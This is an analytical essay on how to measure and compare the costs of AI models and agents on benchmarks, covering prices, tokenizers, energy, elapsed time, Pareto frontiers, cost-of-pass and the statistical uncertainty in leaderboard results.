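Prices also change over time. If the provider halved its output price to $15 per million tokens, each task in the worked example would cost $0.16 instead of $0.25, even though the model would do the same work.

Kapoor and colleagues deal with this objection by separating two uses of benchmarks. In model evaluation, researchers want to know which changes to a model's design or training data improve its accuracy. In downstream evaluation, developers want to know which model or agent to use in a product.

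Kapoor and colleagues recommend against using dollar costs in model evaluation. A scientific benchmark should give the same result next year as it does today, and it should treat competitors equally. Dollar costs tend to fall over time, and a large provider may charge less because of its scale. Researchers therefore tend to compare models by their size or by the computation used to train them. If two models were trained with the same amount of computation, a difference in accuracy is more likely to come from better design or data. The same reasoning applies to computation used during the test, since models can now raise their scores by generating more text.

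In downstream evaluation, buyers want to know the cost in dollars. A fall in price may change which system is the best choice, so Kapoor and colleagues think it would be counterproductive to keep the evaluation fixed. They want separate benchmarks for buyers, or at least separate versions of existing ones, because a test designed for researchers may present tasks in a way users never would, as NovelQA does.

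Unstable prices seem to be a problem only for people who use dollars to answer a scientific question. But researchers comparing closed models usually have to use tokens or prices, because the developers rarely disclose how much computation a response takes.

Kapoor and colleagues want input and output token counts published alongside dollar costs. This was a sensible remedy for changing prices in 2024, but cached tokens now need a separate count. A reader who knew only that each task in the worked example used 50,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens would calculate a cost of $0.43, the same error as ignoring the cache.

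### Tokens as a unit

Token counts don't change when prices do, but they are hard to compare across model families because tokenizers, which split text into tokens, vary from one family to another. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) tried ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. The number of characters per token differed between tokenizers by about 20% to 50% on most kinds of text, and by 100% on numbers and emojis. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" can be four to nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

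In tests with common English words, the rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of a word overestimates the number of tokens that Claude and Gemini models use and underestimates the number for DeepSeek and Mistral models. With words picked at random from a dictionary, the average falls to between 0.35 and 0.45 words per token.

Suppose two models give identical answers and both are priced at $30 per million output tokens. If one tokenizer splits the answer into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,350, the second answer costs 35% more, though a table of list prices would show no difference.

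When Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, it kept prices at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens but changed the tokenizer. In its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, the company said that the same input could become 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models, checked the effect on actual bills. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville analysed over a million requests from customers who had switched to Opus 4.7 from its predecessor. OpenRouter counts every four ordinary characters as one token to keep the unit constant. Relative to this unit, Opus 4.7 used 32% to 45% more tokens per prompt than its predecessor.

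Bills rose by less than the token count. For prompts longer than 2,000 tokens, the cost for the same amount of text rose by 12% to 27%, because many of the extra tokens came from the cache at a 90% discount. For shorter prompts, the cost fell by 1.6%, because Opus 4.7 gave answers that were 62% shorter. The requests before and after the switch were not identical, so changes in what customers were doing may explain part of the difference. But the example shows that three measures can change differently after one upgrade. The list price stayed the same, the token count rose by a third or more, and most customers' costs rose by an amount between the two.

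One model can even split the same text into tokens in more than one way. So, according to *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025), two customers can send the same prompt to the same model, receive identical answers and pay different amounts. This happens mostly with answers in languages other than English.

Models use different tokenizers, so Artificial Analysis measures every model's speed in tokens from one OpenAI tokenizer to make the speeds comparable. It has to use each model's own tokens for prices, because providers charge for those.

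Even when token counts use the same unit, a large model needs more computation per token than a small one. Token counts are therefore best for comparing settings of one model, and are only a rough guide to the resources used across models.

### Arithmetic operations and GPU-hours

Running a language model is mostly multiplying and adding numbers. A common estimate is two operations per token for each active parameter. By this estimate, a model with 10 billion active parameters would need about 320 trillion operations for one task in the worked example, which has 10,000 fresh input tokens and 6,000 output tokens.

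An operation count doesn't depend on prices or hardware speed, which makes it attractive for scientific comparisons. However, it treats reading a token and writing a token as equal work. Hardware can process a whole prompt in parallel, but it has to write the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it fetches the model's parameters and the stored conversation from memory. Moving this data, rather than doing the arithmetic, often limits the speed, and an operation count doesn't include data movement.

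The number of active parameters is an even cruder measure on its own. Kapoor and colleagues objected to Mistral's use of it because customers who pay by the token need to know what the results cost, not how many parameters are active.

More recent measurements suggest that active parameters don't predict energy use well either. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) ran three models on two tests of social bias. One model, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, used 0.45 kilowatt-hours (kWh) on the text-based test. Another, which uses all of its 7 billion parameters for each token, used 0.18 kWh. Across Yang and Armour's much larger set of models, the rank correlation with energy was 0.28 to 0.52 for active parameters and 0.70 to 0.79 for the number of tokens generated.

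GPU-hours are easy to record for anyone who runs a model on their own machines. Ten GPUs running for three hours make 30 GPU-hours. But an old GPU does less computation in an hour than a new one, and an idle hour counts as much as a busy one. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on two GPUs, which together drew about 800 watts while the model was writing and about 150 watts while it waited for tests and other tools.

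Using fewer GPU-hours can also mean using more energy. El Kady and colleagues found that processing more questions at once cut one model's run from 73 minutes to 56 but raised its energy use by 15%. In Yang and Armour's comparison, a small desktop machine's GPU used 53% to 62% as much energy as the workstation GPU but took much longer, so it used more GPU-hours.

A commercial provider's GPUs usually serve many customers at once, so a single run has a GPU-hour figure only if the provider chooses a rule for dividing up the shared GPU time.

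### Energy

Energy is power multiplied by time. Evaluators can measure it by reading a GPU's power sensors many times a second and adding up the energy used over each interval. This requires control of the hardware, so outsiders can measure open models directly but have to estimate the figures for closed ones.

The measured energy depends on how much of the machine the evaluator includes. Luo and colleagues measured an entire server while an agent built on an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, worked on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The server drew 1,406 watts on average. Its two GPUs drew 785 watts and its CPUs 333, and most of the rest went to fans and power supply losses. An evaluator who read only the GPU sensors would have missed 44% of the energy. The whole server used about 0.83 kWh per task on average, which costs about 17 cents at 20 cents per kWh.

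Counting more components can also erase an apparent energy advantage. In Yang and Armour's comparison, the desktop machine used about 60% as much energy as the workstation GPU when they counted only the GPUs. When they included the desktop's memory and main processor, which share a package with its GPU, it used 3% more than the workstation GPU. The second comparison still leaves out the workstation's main processor, so it overstates the desktop's relative energy use.

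The number of requests a server handles at once can matter even more. A server can batch requests, fetching the model's parameters from memory once and using them for the whole batch. Luo and colleagues found that raising the load from 1 to 16 requests per second reduced energy per output token from 2.96 joules to 0.92. The coding agent, which worked alone on one task at a time, used 58.4 joules per output token, 63 times as much as the busy server. Batching explains only part of this gap, because the agent also reread a growing conversation and spent time waiting for tools. Yang and Armour isolated the effect of batching better by repeating the same requests one at a time on a large server, which raised energy per token 6.6-fold on average and between 3-fold and 18-fold in individual cases.

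The estimate of 0.83 kWh per task is reasonable for one agent running on its own server, but probably too high for the same agent on a busy commercial service.

Batching also makes it harder to measure the energy used by a single request. *Balancing Sustainability And Performance* (2026) reports that requests overlap too much to separate their energy, so it estimates each request's energy by multiplying an average per token by the number of output tokens. This assumes that all output tokens use the same energy. In Yang and Armour's longest runs, tokens near the end of an answer used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those near the beginning, so this method would underestimate the energy used in long reasoning.

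Yang and Armour measured the energy that 86 versions of open models used on seven benchmarks while the hardware was fully loaded. Ranking the systems by the number of tokens they generated put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order of energy use. Two of Google's small Gemma models generated almost the same number of tokens, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

Models with similar scores used very different amounts of energy. IBM's Granite-4.2-30b, with reasoning switched on, averaged 77.6 points and used 1,307 watt-hours per benchmark run, while a Gemma model without reasoning averaged 79.5 points and used 49 watt-hours. For models that can run with or without reasoning, switching it on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 and typically raised the score by 4.5 points, though the score fell in 8 of 44 comparisons. Some of these scores fell because the models reached their token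 limit before finishing.

Absolute energy use varied widely with the hardware, but the order of the systems hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between machines. This is a good reason to use energy in scientific comparisons of open models, as long as they all run on the same machine under the same load.

Energy is a much weaker substitute for dollars. The GPUs used 1.34 megawatt-hours over the entire study, including failed and repeated runs. At 20 cents per kWh, this electricity would cost $268, a small fraction of the price of the hardware.

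Methods meant to save energy sometimes increase its use. Yang and Armour found that storing a model's numbers in an 8-bit format called FP8 cut energy use by about a quarter. El Kady and colleagues used a different 8-bit format, INT8, and energy use rose to between 1.8 and 4.3 times the original level. The studies also used different software and batch sizes, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show why evaluators should measure savings instead of assuming them.

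For agents, comparisons of energy use also depend on whether the evaluator divides energy by tokens or by tasks. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that 4-bit models generally used less energy per token, but some needed so many extra tokens that they used up to 3.5 times as much energy per completed task. A review, *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), suggests that energy per successful task may be a better measure than energy per token. This seems clearly right for agents, since users want finished tasks.

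### Elapsed time

Time matters to someone waiting for an answer, and evaluators define it in several ways. Artificial Analysis measures how long a model's first token takes to arrive, how fast the model then writes, and how long the full response takes. It also publishes a time per task, which it calculates by dividing output tokens by writing speed. At 100 tokens per second, the 6,000 output tokens in the worked example take one minute.

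This time per task leaves out the wait for the first token and other overhead. The difference may be small for a model answering a question, but an agent may spend much longer running tests or searching files. If its tools take four minutes, a task that appears to take one minute takes five.

Customers can also pay for faster responses, as with Anthropic's fast mode. Elapsed time can fall while the amount of work stays the same or even rises.

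Parallel sampling, in which a system generates several answers at once, is the clearest case. Suppose the model in the worked example makes ten attempts at a task, each with 6,000 output tokens. The attempts take ten minutes if run one after another, or one minute if run in parallel on a service with enough spare hardware. Either way, the model writes 60,000 tokens and performs the same arithmetic, and the output costs $1.80. The parallel attempts may use less energy because the server can batch them. As Emadi notes, a total token count does not distinguish the two cases, and some work cannot run in parallel because each step depends on the one before.

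Running attempts in parallel can increase total computation. If a reliable test can identify correct answers, a system that makes attempts one at a time can stop at the first success. With a 50% chance of success each time, it needs about two attempts on average, which take two minutes and use $0.36 of output. Running all ten attempts at once takes one minute but costs $1.80, five times as much.

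## Ways to compare systems on score and cost together

Once an evaluator has settled on a measure of cost, each system has two numbers instead of one. There are several ways to compare systems on both, and they can pick different winners from the same results. Five invented systems show how:

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $0.10 |
| B | 72% | $0.50 |
| C | 75% | $3.00 |
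| D | 68% | $0.80 |
| E | 62% | $0.40 |

### The Pareto frontier

One system dominates another if it does at least as well on both score and cost and better on at least one of them. The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that no other system dominates. B dominates D because it solves more tasks for less money. No system dominates A, B, C or E, so those four make up the frontier.

This method assumes only that buyers prefer higher scores and lower costs. They don't have to say how much a point is worth to them. Nobody has a reason to choose D unless it is better at something the table leaves out.

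The frontier leaves most of the decision open. C is on the frontier because it scores 3 points more than B, although it costs six times as much. The cheapest system is always on the frontier, even if it scores zero. Adding more measures makes the frontier less selective. If D answers faster than B, a frontier for score, cost and time also includes D.

The test also needs a cost for each system. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of agent teams contains 474 comparisons between a team and a simpler baseline. In 51 of them, the baseline demonstrably dominated the team on accuracy and cost. In another 274, the team was no more accurate than the baseline, but the data didn't include costs, so nobody can tell whether the baseline dominated it.

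### Mixing two systems

E is on the frontier, but a buyer with many tasks can do better by sending each task to A or B at random. If a share q of the tasks goes to B, the average results are

score = 60 + 12q points, cost = $0.10 + $0.40q.

With q = 3/4, the mix costs $0.40 per task, the same as E, but scores 69%, 7 points higher than E. The convex frontier, which accounts for such mixes, consists of A, B and C and the straight lines that join them, and E falls below it.

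Kapoor and colleagues draw their frontiers this way. In their HumanEval experiment, a single GPT-4 attempt scored 89.6%, but it is off the frontier because a mix of escalation and warming would have scored about 91% for the same money.

The convex frontier assumes that the buyer cares about the average over many tasks and can run both systems. It doesn't suit a buyer who needs every task to go to a system that scores at least 65%, because a quarter of the tasks still go to A, which scores below that. Maintaining two systems also costs money that the formula leaves out.

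Running B only on the tasks A fails can work better than random mixing, which is the crudest way to combine systems. Suppose a free automatic test could tell whether A had solved a task. B would then run on only 40% of the tasks. If B's average cost on those tasks were no higher than usual, the combination's average cost would be at most $0.10 + 0.4 × $0.50 = $0.30 per task. The combination would dominate B, because its score would still be at least 72% with B attempting every task A missed.

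Without such a test, the cheap model has to judge its own answers. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give the error rate of a cascade, in which a small model passes the questions it is unsure about to a big one:

e = (1 − d)·e(small) + d·e(big) + Cov(D, big wrong) − Cov(D, small wrong)

Here d is the share of questions passed on, and D is 1 for a question the small model passes on and 0 otherwise. If the small model passes questions on at random, both covariances are zero and the formula gives the straight line of the convex frontier. The more reliably the small model passes on the questions it would get wrong, the lower the error rate.

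In Zellinger and Thomson's tests on hard mathematics questions, Llama 3.1 405B did worse on its own than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but made a better first stage because it was better at judging its own answers. Llama 3.1 405B also graded every answer in the experiment, which may have biased the results slightly in its favor. Still, a system can be a useful component even if it looks pointless on a frontier of single systems.

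### Fixed budgets

Another approach is to set a budget, b, and compare only the systems that fit it:

S(b) = the highest score among systems with cost ≤ b.

C wins with a budget of $3.00 per task, and B wins with $1.00. Comparing systems at a fixed budget suits buyers with a spending limit and researchers who want to rule out extra computation as the cause of a higher score, as Tran and Kiela did with fixed token budgets.

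But whoever sets the budget can also determine which system wins. At $0.45, the best single system is E, which scores 62%. Raising the budget to $0.50 would make B affordable, and B scores 10 points higher. A reader who saw only the results at $0.45 would not know this.

A limit on average cost is also different from a cap on each task. Suppose system B spends $0.20 on nine tasks out of ten and $3.20 on the tenth, an average of $0.50. B fits an average budget of $1.00 per task, but a $1.00 cap on each task would stop it on 10% of tasks, probably the hard ones.

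Evaluators can misjudge whether a system fits the budget if they test it on only some of the tasks. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalysed runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, including 34 runs on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Medium-difficulty tasks are attractive for a cheap evaluation because they separate good agents from bad ones, but agents spent $2.59 per attempt on them and $4.38 on the hardest tasks. Testing only the medium tasks typically underestimated the cost of the full benchmark by 20%. Adding a separate random sample of tasks to measure cost almost eliminated the error on this benchmark.

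### Curves of score against budget

An evaluator can avoid choosing a single budget by publishing scores at many budgets. This may change how a system like D compares with others. Suppose D reached 78% with a budget of $3.00 per task. It would then beat C at the same cost, even though B dominates D at the one setting shown in the table.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed curves of this kind for a different budget, the one that researchers spend on developing a model. Researchers often train a model many times with randomly chosen settings and keep the best version, so more trials give a better result. The expected best score from n trials is

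E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over the scores observed, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. The bracket is the probability that the best of n trials scores exactly v. If three trials scored 60, 70 and 80, the expected score of one trial is 70, and the expected best of two is 60 × 1/9 + 70 × 3/9 + 80 × 5/9 = 74.4.

The best-scoring system can change with the budget, which a comparison of final scores alone would not show. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials for each of two text classifiers. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected score for budgets of fewer than 10 trials, and a neural network did better with larger budgets. In another experiment, each of three ways of representing words was the best choice at some budget, from under two hours of training to ten days.

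The formula can count the same trial twice, which lowers the estimate. Averaging over the three possible pairs of different trials gives 76.7 instead of 74.4. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the estimator is biased and tends to err low, and derived an unbiased alternative. The paper criticizes the estimator, not the use of a curve. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of four decades of writing about evaluation, lists such curves among the remedies for reporting a score alone.

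For reasoning models, the horizontal axis usually shows the cost of answering on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same factor. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the research organisation Forethought, explains why a straight line on such a chart is less impressive than it looks. If a score rises by 10 points each time spending rises tenfold, a system that scores 40% at $0.10 needs $100 to reach 70%. Retrying and keeping the best answer often produces a similar line, so the line is not evidence of a clever method.

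Ord's main example was OpenAI's results on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The o3 model scored far higher than o1, but the chart didn't show results for both models at the same cost. Even the cheaper setting of o3 used more than ten times as much computation as the cheapest setting of o1, and the expensive setting used more than a thousand times as much. To tell which system is better for the money, their curves of score against cost have to cover some of the same costs.

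The costs were uncertain too. In April, Ord (2025) pointed out that the estimate for o3's cheaper setting had risen from $20 to $200 per task. He presumed that the estimate for the expensive setting had risen from $3,000 to $30,000.

Ord thinks a steeper curve, or one that levels off at a higher score, would show substantial progress. He is less impressed by a curve that only moves to the left, which means the same scores at a fraction of the price. That makes sense for someone studying the limits of a method, but a buyer would welcome a tenfold price cut whatever the slope.

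*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises a different objection, that systems may be spending more because they are doing bigger tasks. An agent that spends $5 on a job a person would do for $50, and $50 on a job a person would do for $500, spends ten times as much on the second job but still only a tenth of the human cost. The post therefore proposes plotting cost as a fraction of human cost. Its charts use made-up data, so they explain the distinction without showing how often it matters. The proposal seems sensible for benchmarks whose tasks vary a lot in size, provided there are decent estimates of what a person would charge for each task.

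### Cost per correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine score and cost into one number:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt succeeds.

If attempts are independent and succeed with probability p, a correct answer takes 1/p attempts on average. The expected cost of those attempts, called cost-of-pass, is about $0.17 for A, $0.65 for E, $0.69 for B, $1.18 for D and $4.00 for C. By this measure, A is the best system and E is slightly better than B. But for every 100 tasks, B solves 10 more than E and costs $10 more, so anyone who values a correct answer at more than $1 should prefer B to E.

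Inverting the ratio gives "points per dollar", which is 600 for A, 144 for B and 25 for C. A system F that solves 10% of tasks at $0.01 each would get 1,000 points per dollar, beating all three despite failing 90% of tasks. A developer could raise F's ratio further by halving its cost, even if its score fell to 6%. The ratio favours such systems because cost can fall almost to zero, whereas a score can't exceed 100%.

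A's cost of $0.17 per correct answer is accurate for the benchmark as a whole, since 100 tasks cost $10 and produce 60 correct answers. It is less reliable as a forecast of what one particular task will cost to solve. If A has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt, retrying until it succeeds will cost $0.17 per task on average. But if A always solves the same 60 tasks and never solves the other 40, retrying those 40 wastes money.

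Zellinger and Thomson reject cost-of-pass because accuracy across many questions doesn't describe repeated attempts at one question. Their objection holds when someone divides a benchmark's average cost by its average score. It is weaker against Erol and colleagues' formula, which uses a separate success rate for each problem, estimated from repeated attempts.

A problem that a system never solves has an infinite cost-of-pass, and one such problem makes the benchmark's average infinite. Erol and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the buyer can hire a human expert who always succeeds. The cost of each problem is then the lower of the system's cost-of-pass and the expert's cost.

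Suppose an expert charges $20 to solve a task the system can't, and each system either always or never solves a given task. The average cost per task with A is 0.6 × $0.10 + 0.4 × $20 = $8.06. It is $5.96 with B and $7.25 with C, so B is now the cheapest. These figures assume the buyer knows in advance which tasks the system can't solve. A buyer who has to find out also pays for the failed attempts, so the average costs rise to $8.10 for A, $6.10 for B and $8.00 for C.

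The expert's fee works as a penalty for failure, so it can affect the ranking. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Erol and colleagues first found that OpenAI's o1 had the lowest cost, at $8.07 compared with $8.18 for o3-mini. When they assumed Indian wages for the expert, o3-mini cost less, at $4.13 compared with $4.24 for o1. These gaps are small enough to be noise, but a shift toward o3-mini makes sense, because it cost much less per attempt and the lower wages made failures cheaper.

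Multiple-choice tests let a model get a low cost-of-pass by guessing. A random guesser has a 25% chance of answering any four-option question correctly, so its success rate is never zero and it never needs the expert. Erol and colleagues told a small model to guess on GPQA-Diamond and calculated a cost-of-pass of $0.0002, tens of thousands of times lower than o1's. Their suggested remedies include leaving guessers out, reordering the options and requiring the same answer each time, and counting a success only after several correct answers in a row.

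Cost-of-pass also assumes someone can recognise a correct answer. A programmer may have tests for that, but a client asking for legal advice usually doesn't. If nobody can check the answers, the buyer doesn't know when to stop retrying. In that case, $0.10 spent on A buys an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and no amount of money reliably buys a correct one. Emadi draws a similar distinction between coverage, the share of questions for which at least one of many attempts is right, and the accuracy of the single answer a user receives.

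If checking is possible but costs money, the formula becomes

cost-of-pass = (cost of one attempt + cost of one check) ÷ probability of success.

If each check costs $5, the figures are $8.50 for A, $7.64 for B and $10.67 for C. Expensive checks favour accurate systems because every failed attempt wastes a check. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their main results leave out checking costs and the harm from wrong answers.

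### What a correct answer is worth

A buyer who can put a value, v, on a correct answer can calculate the net value of each system:

net value per task = v × score − cost per task.

| System | v = $1 | v = $10 | v = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.50 | $5.90 | $59.90 |
| B | $0.22 | $6.70 | $71.50 |
| C | −$2.25 | $4.50 | $72.00 |
| D | −$0.12 | $6.00 | $67.20 |
| E | $0.22 | $5.80 | $61.60 |

B costs $0.40 more per task than A and solves 12 more tasks in a hundred, so it is better than A when v, the value of a correct answer, exceeds $0.40 / 0.12, or about $3.33. C costs $2.50 more per task than B and solves 3 more tasks in a hundred, so it is better than B when v exceeds about $83. D and E are never the best choice. F, which fails nine tasks in ten, is the best choice only if v is between $0.10 and $0.18.

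These thresholds come from the slopes of the convex frontier. A system's cost-of-pass is the value at which it starts to be worth using at all, even if an alternative would be better.

So far, a wrong answer has cost only the price of the attempt. If each wrong answer also does damage worth h, the same thresholds apply to v + h instead of v. For example, if a correct answer is worth $50 and wrong answers do no other damage, B is better. If each wrong answer also does $50 of damage, v + h is $100 and C is better.

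Zellinger and Thomson apply the same idea with a "price of error", the most a user would pay to avoid one mistake. They add a price for each second of waiting and another for each question the system declines to answer. For medical diagnosis, they multiply an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the estimated 1-in-1,500 or so chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, and get $333. At that price, C would be the best of the five invented systems. The estimate covers the doctor's legal risk but not the harm to the patient, so the true price is presumably higher.

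In Zellinger and Thomson's tests on hard mathematics questions, reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as other models. The reasoning models were still the better choice once a mistake cost more than a few cents. The paper gives both $0.01 and $0.20 as the break-even point. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that businesses should typically use the most powerful model available, but this is too hasty as general advice. A question in their tests cost at most about ten cents, while a task given to an agent can cost dollars, and C shows that the last few dollars may add little to the score.

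A weakness of this method is that an evaluator doesn't know what a correct answer is worth to each buyer, and that value may vary across one buyer's tasks. But an evaluator can publish the thresholds and let buyers compare them with their own v. Few buyers know v exactly, but most could say whether it is nearer $10 or $100.

### When the numbers are uncertain

If the example came from a benchmark of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for B's score would run from about 63% to 81%, so C's 3-point lead could easily be luck. Drawing a frontier makes this problem worse because it selects the systems with the best results, some of which were lucky. The selected systems would tend to score lower if tested again.

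For seven benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Srinivasan and Menzies compared each system on the frontier with the next more expensive one. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant in 27 of the 35 comparisons.

Part of the reason is that the benchmarks are small. Suppose two systems disagree on m tasks, and the same system is right every time. If the systems were equally good, the probability of a result this lopsided would be

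p = 2 × (1/2)ᵐ

which is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. It therefore takes at least six such tasks to get below the usual 5% threshold. On the 48 SWE-bench tasks, six tasks are 12.5 points, so even the 12-point gap between A and B would be too small to detect. In practice each system solves some tasks that the other fails, and Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that a true gap of 20.7 points is needed for an 80% chance of detecting it.

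The most accurate SWE-bench run cost $170.78, and another run that scored 14.6 points lower cost $34.16. If the gap is real, each additional solved problem cost about $20, which is cheap compared with a programmer's time. But the gap is not statistically significant, so it may not be real, though that doesn't mean the two systems are equal. Srinivasan and Menzies could be reasonably confident that the difference was within 10 points for only 4.8% of the pairs of runs.

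Costs have sampling error too. In five runs of the HumanEval experiment, the total cost of one agent ranged from $5.11 to $7.08. Cost-of-pass is especially unstable for weak systems, because it divides cost by an uncertain success rate. A system that attempts 100 tasks at $0.10 each and solves 2 has a cost-of-pass of $5.00, and two more successes by chance would halve it.

Accounting errors can be much larger, and running more tasks doesn't reduce them. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the leaderboard's costs from token counts at uniform prices. The typical published figure agreed with theirs, but one was 11.7 times too high, apparently because cached tokens were counted twice. Others were five times too high because they were based on OpenAI's old prices for o3. Either error could remove a good system from the frontier.

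Evaluators can at least show the uncertainty. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) treats systems as tied if their 95% confidence intervals overlap. This is simple but too cautious, because two intervals can overlap even when a task-by-task comparison shows a clear difference. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) puts intervals around the frontiers by bootstrapping (redrawing the questions at random many times and recalculating the result). Evaluators who keep each task's score and cost together while redrawing can also count how often each system lands on the frontier.

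A buyer who needs only one good system can spend much less than a full comparison costs. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated successive halving, which spends a small equal sum on each candidate, drops the worse half and repeats. Testing all 34 SWE-bench runs on every task cost about $5,400. With about $354, successive halving chose a system that was within the spending limit and statistically indistinguishable from the best system within that limit 80% of the time. The simulation assumed that the buyer knew the cost of each task in advance, and the method's advantage over others shrank without that knowledge. Even with a quarter of the full budget, it found the single most accurate affordable system only 60.5% of the time.

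## How costs change comparisons between current systems

Reporting cost alongside scores can rule out a system when another scores at least as well for less money. When the higher-scoring system costs more, the choice can depend on the buyer's budget. When the higher-scoring system is also cheaper, including cost doesn't change the choice. Results from 2025 and 2026 include all three outcomes.

### Agents under one shared set-up

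The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs different agents through the same software, which makes their costs easier to compare. For their 2025 paper, Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in web browsing, coding, scientific research and customer service, making 21,730 attempts at tasks. Their software sends tasks to hundreds of virtual machines, logs every call to a model and adds up the tokens. They converted tokens to dollars using the list prices on 24 September 2025. They could afford to run most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark only once.

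The starkest contrast is on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on websites. Claude Sonnet 4 with the BrowserUse scaffold solved 40% of the tasks for $1,577 ($5.26 per task), while GPT-5 at medium effort with the SeeAct scaffold solved 42% for $171 ($0.57 per task).

The scores are too close to rank, because the two-point difference is six tasks out of 300 and each score has a margin of error of more than five points. A ninefold difference in average cost over 300 tasks is much harder to attribute to chance. A reader who saw the costs as well as the scores would rule out the Claude agent, unless it was better at something the benchmark doesn't test.

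The two agents also had different scaffolds, so this comparison doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4 itself is wasteful. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models were more accurate with BrowserUse and OpenAI's models with SeeAct, so no single scaffold would have been best for both.

Cost seems to matter less in a second comparison, from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reasoning. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that HAL's general-purpose agent with OpenAI's o3 scored 28.5% for $2,828, while another agent scored 57.6% for $1,686. Anyone choosing by score alone would have picked the second agent, which also cost less.

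However, there are two reasons to be cautious about the $2,828 figure. Kapoor and colleagues left the general-purpose agent's GAIA runs out of their main analysis because they had not completed them for every model. The figure may also be one of the o3 costs that Srinivasan and Menzies found to be five times too high, in which case the correct cost is about $566. The o3 agent would still be inaccurate, but it would be cheap, and a buyer with $600 might have a reason to choose it.

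### Most expensive runs were not worth it

On average across the nine benchmarks, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier of accuracy and cost. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one benchmark. DeepSeek R1 was never on the frontier, and Claude Opus 4.1 was on it for one of the eight benchmarks where Kapoor and colleagues tested that model.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven benchmarks, more than any other model. This is weaker evidence of its quality than it seems, because HAL's frontier starts from a hypothetical agent with zero cost and zero accuracy. The first real system on such a frontier is always the one with the most points per dollar, which favours very cheap models. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for Opus 4.1.

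Buyers do face a real choice between some models on the frontier. On ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of data analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. GPT-5 is the better choice if its lead is real and solving more tasks is worth the extra cost, but the benchmark has only 102 tasks, so a three-point gap amounts to three tasks.

The frontier changes when the horizontal axis shows tokens instead of dollars. Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three benchmarks but on the dollar frontier for only one. It used fairly few tokens, but its output cost $75 per million tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-5. A price cut could therefore make Opus 4.1 more competitive on cost without any change to the model. This is realistic, since OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% after its release.

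### More reasoning effort, in 2025 and 2026

Kapoor and colleagues also compared low and high reasoning effort, using o4-mini at its low and high settings and three Claude models with reasoning switched off and set to high. They say in their summary that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the detailed finding is only that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

If extra effort made no difference, chance alone would lower the score in nearly half of the comparisons and produce some ties, so a count of 21 out of 36 is about what one would expect. The data are therefore good evidence that extra effort did not reliably help these agents, but poor evidence that it harmed them. The "high" setting for the Claude models was also only 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is small by current standards.

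Artificial Analysis (2026) found that raising Claude Opus 5.5 from low to maximum effort increased its Intelligence Index score from 35 to 58 and its cost per task from $0.98 to $10.04. Over the same range, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 29 points and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gained 20.

The effort setting can also affect whether a model is worth considering. Opus 5.5 at low effort costs $0.98 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort costs $1.27 and scored 55, which is 20 points higher. Between these two, a buyer who wants to spend about a dollar per task should probably choose the cheaper model at high effort over the more expensive model at low effort.

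### What the scaffold contributes

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a 33-fold cost spread across the agent configurations that Exgentic tested. This is the ratio between the most and least expensive configurations, and it does not indicate whether the most expensive one solved more tasks. It still shows that a cost listed under a model's name may depend more on the software around the model than on the model itself.

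In HAL, Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds built for one benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold that used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. With the same models, the specialised scaffolds were more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. On these benchmarks, the choice of scaffold therefore depends on the buyer's budget, even after they have chosen a model.

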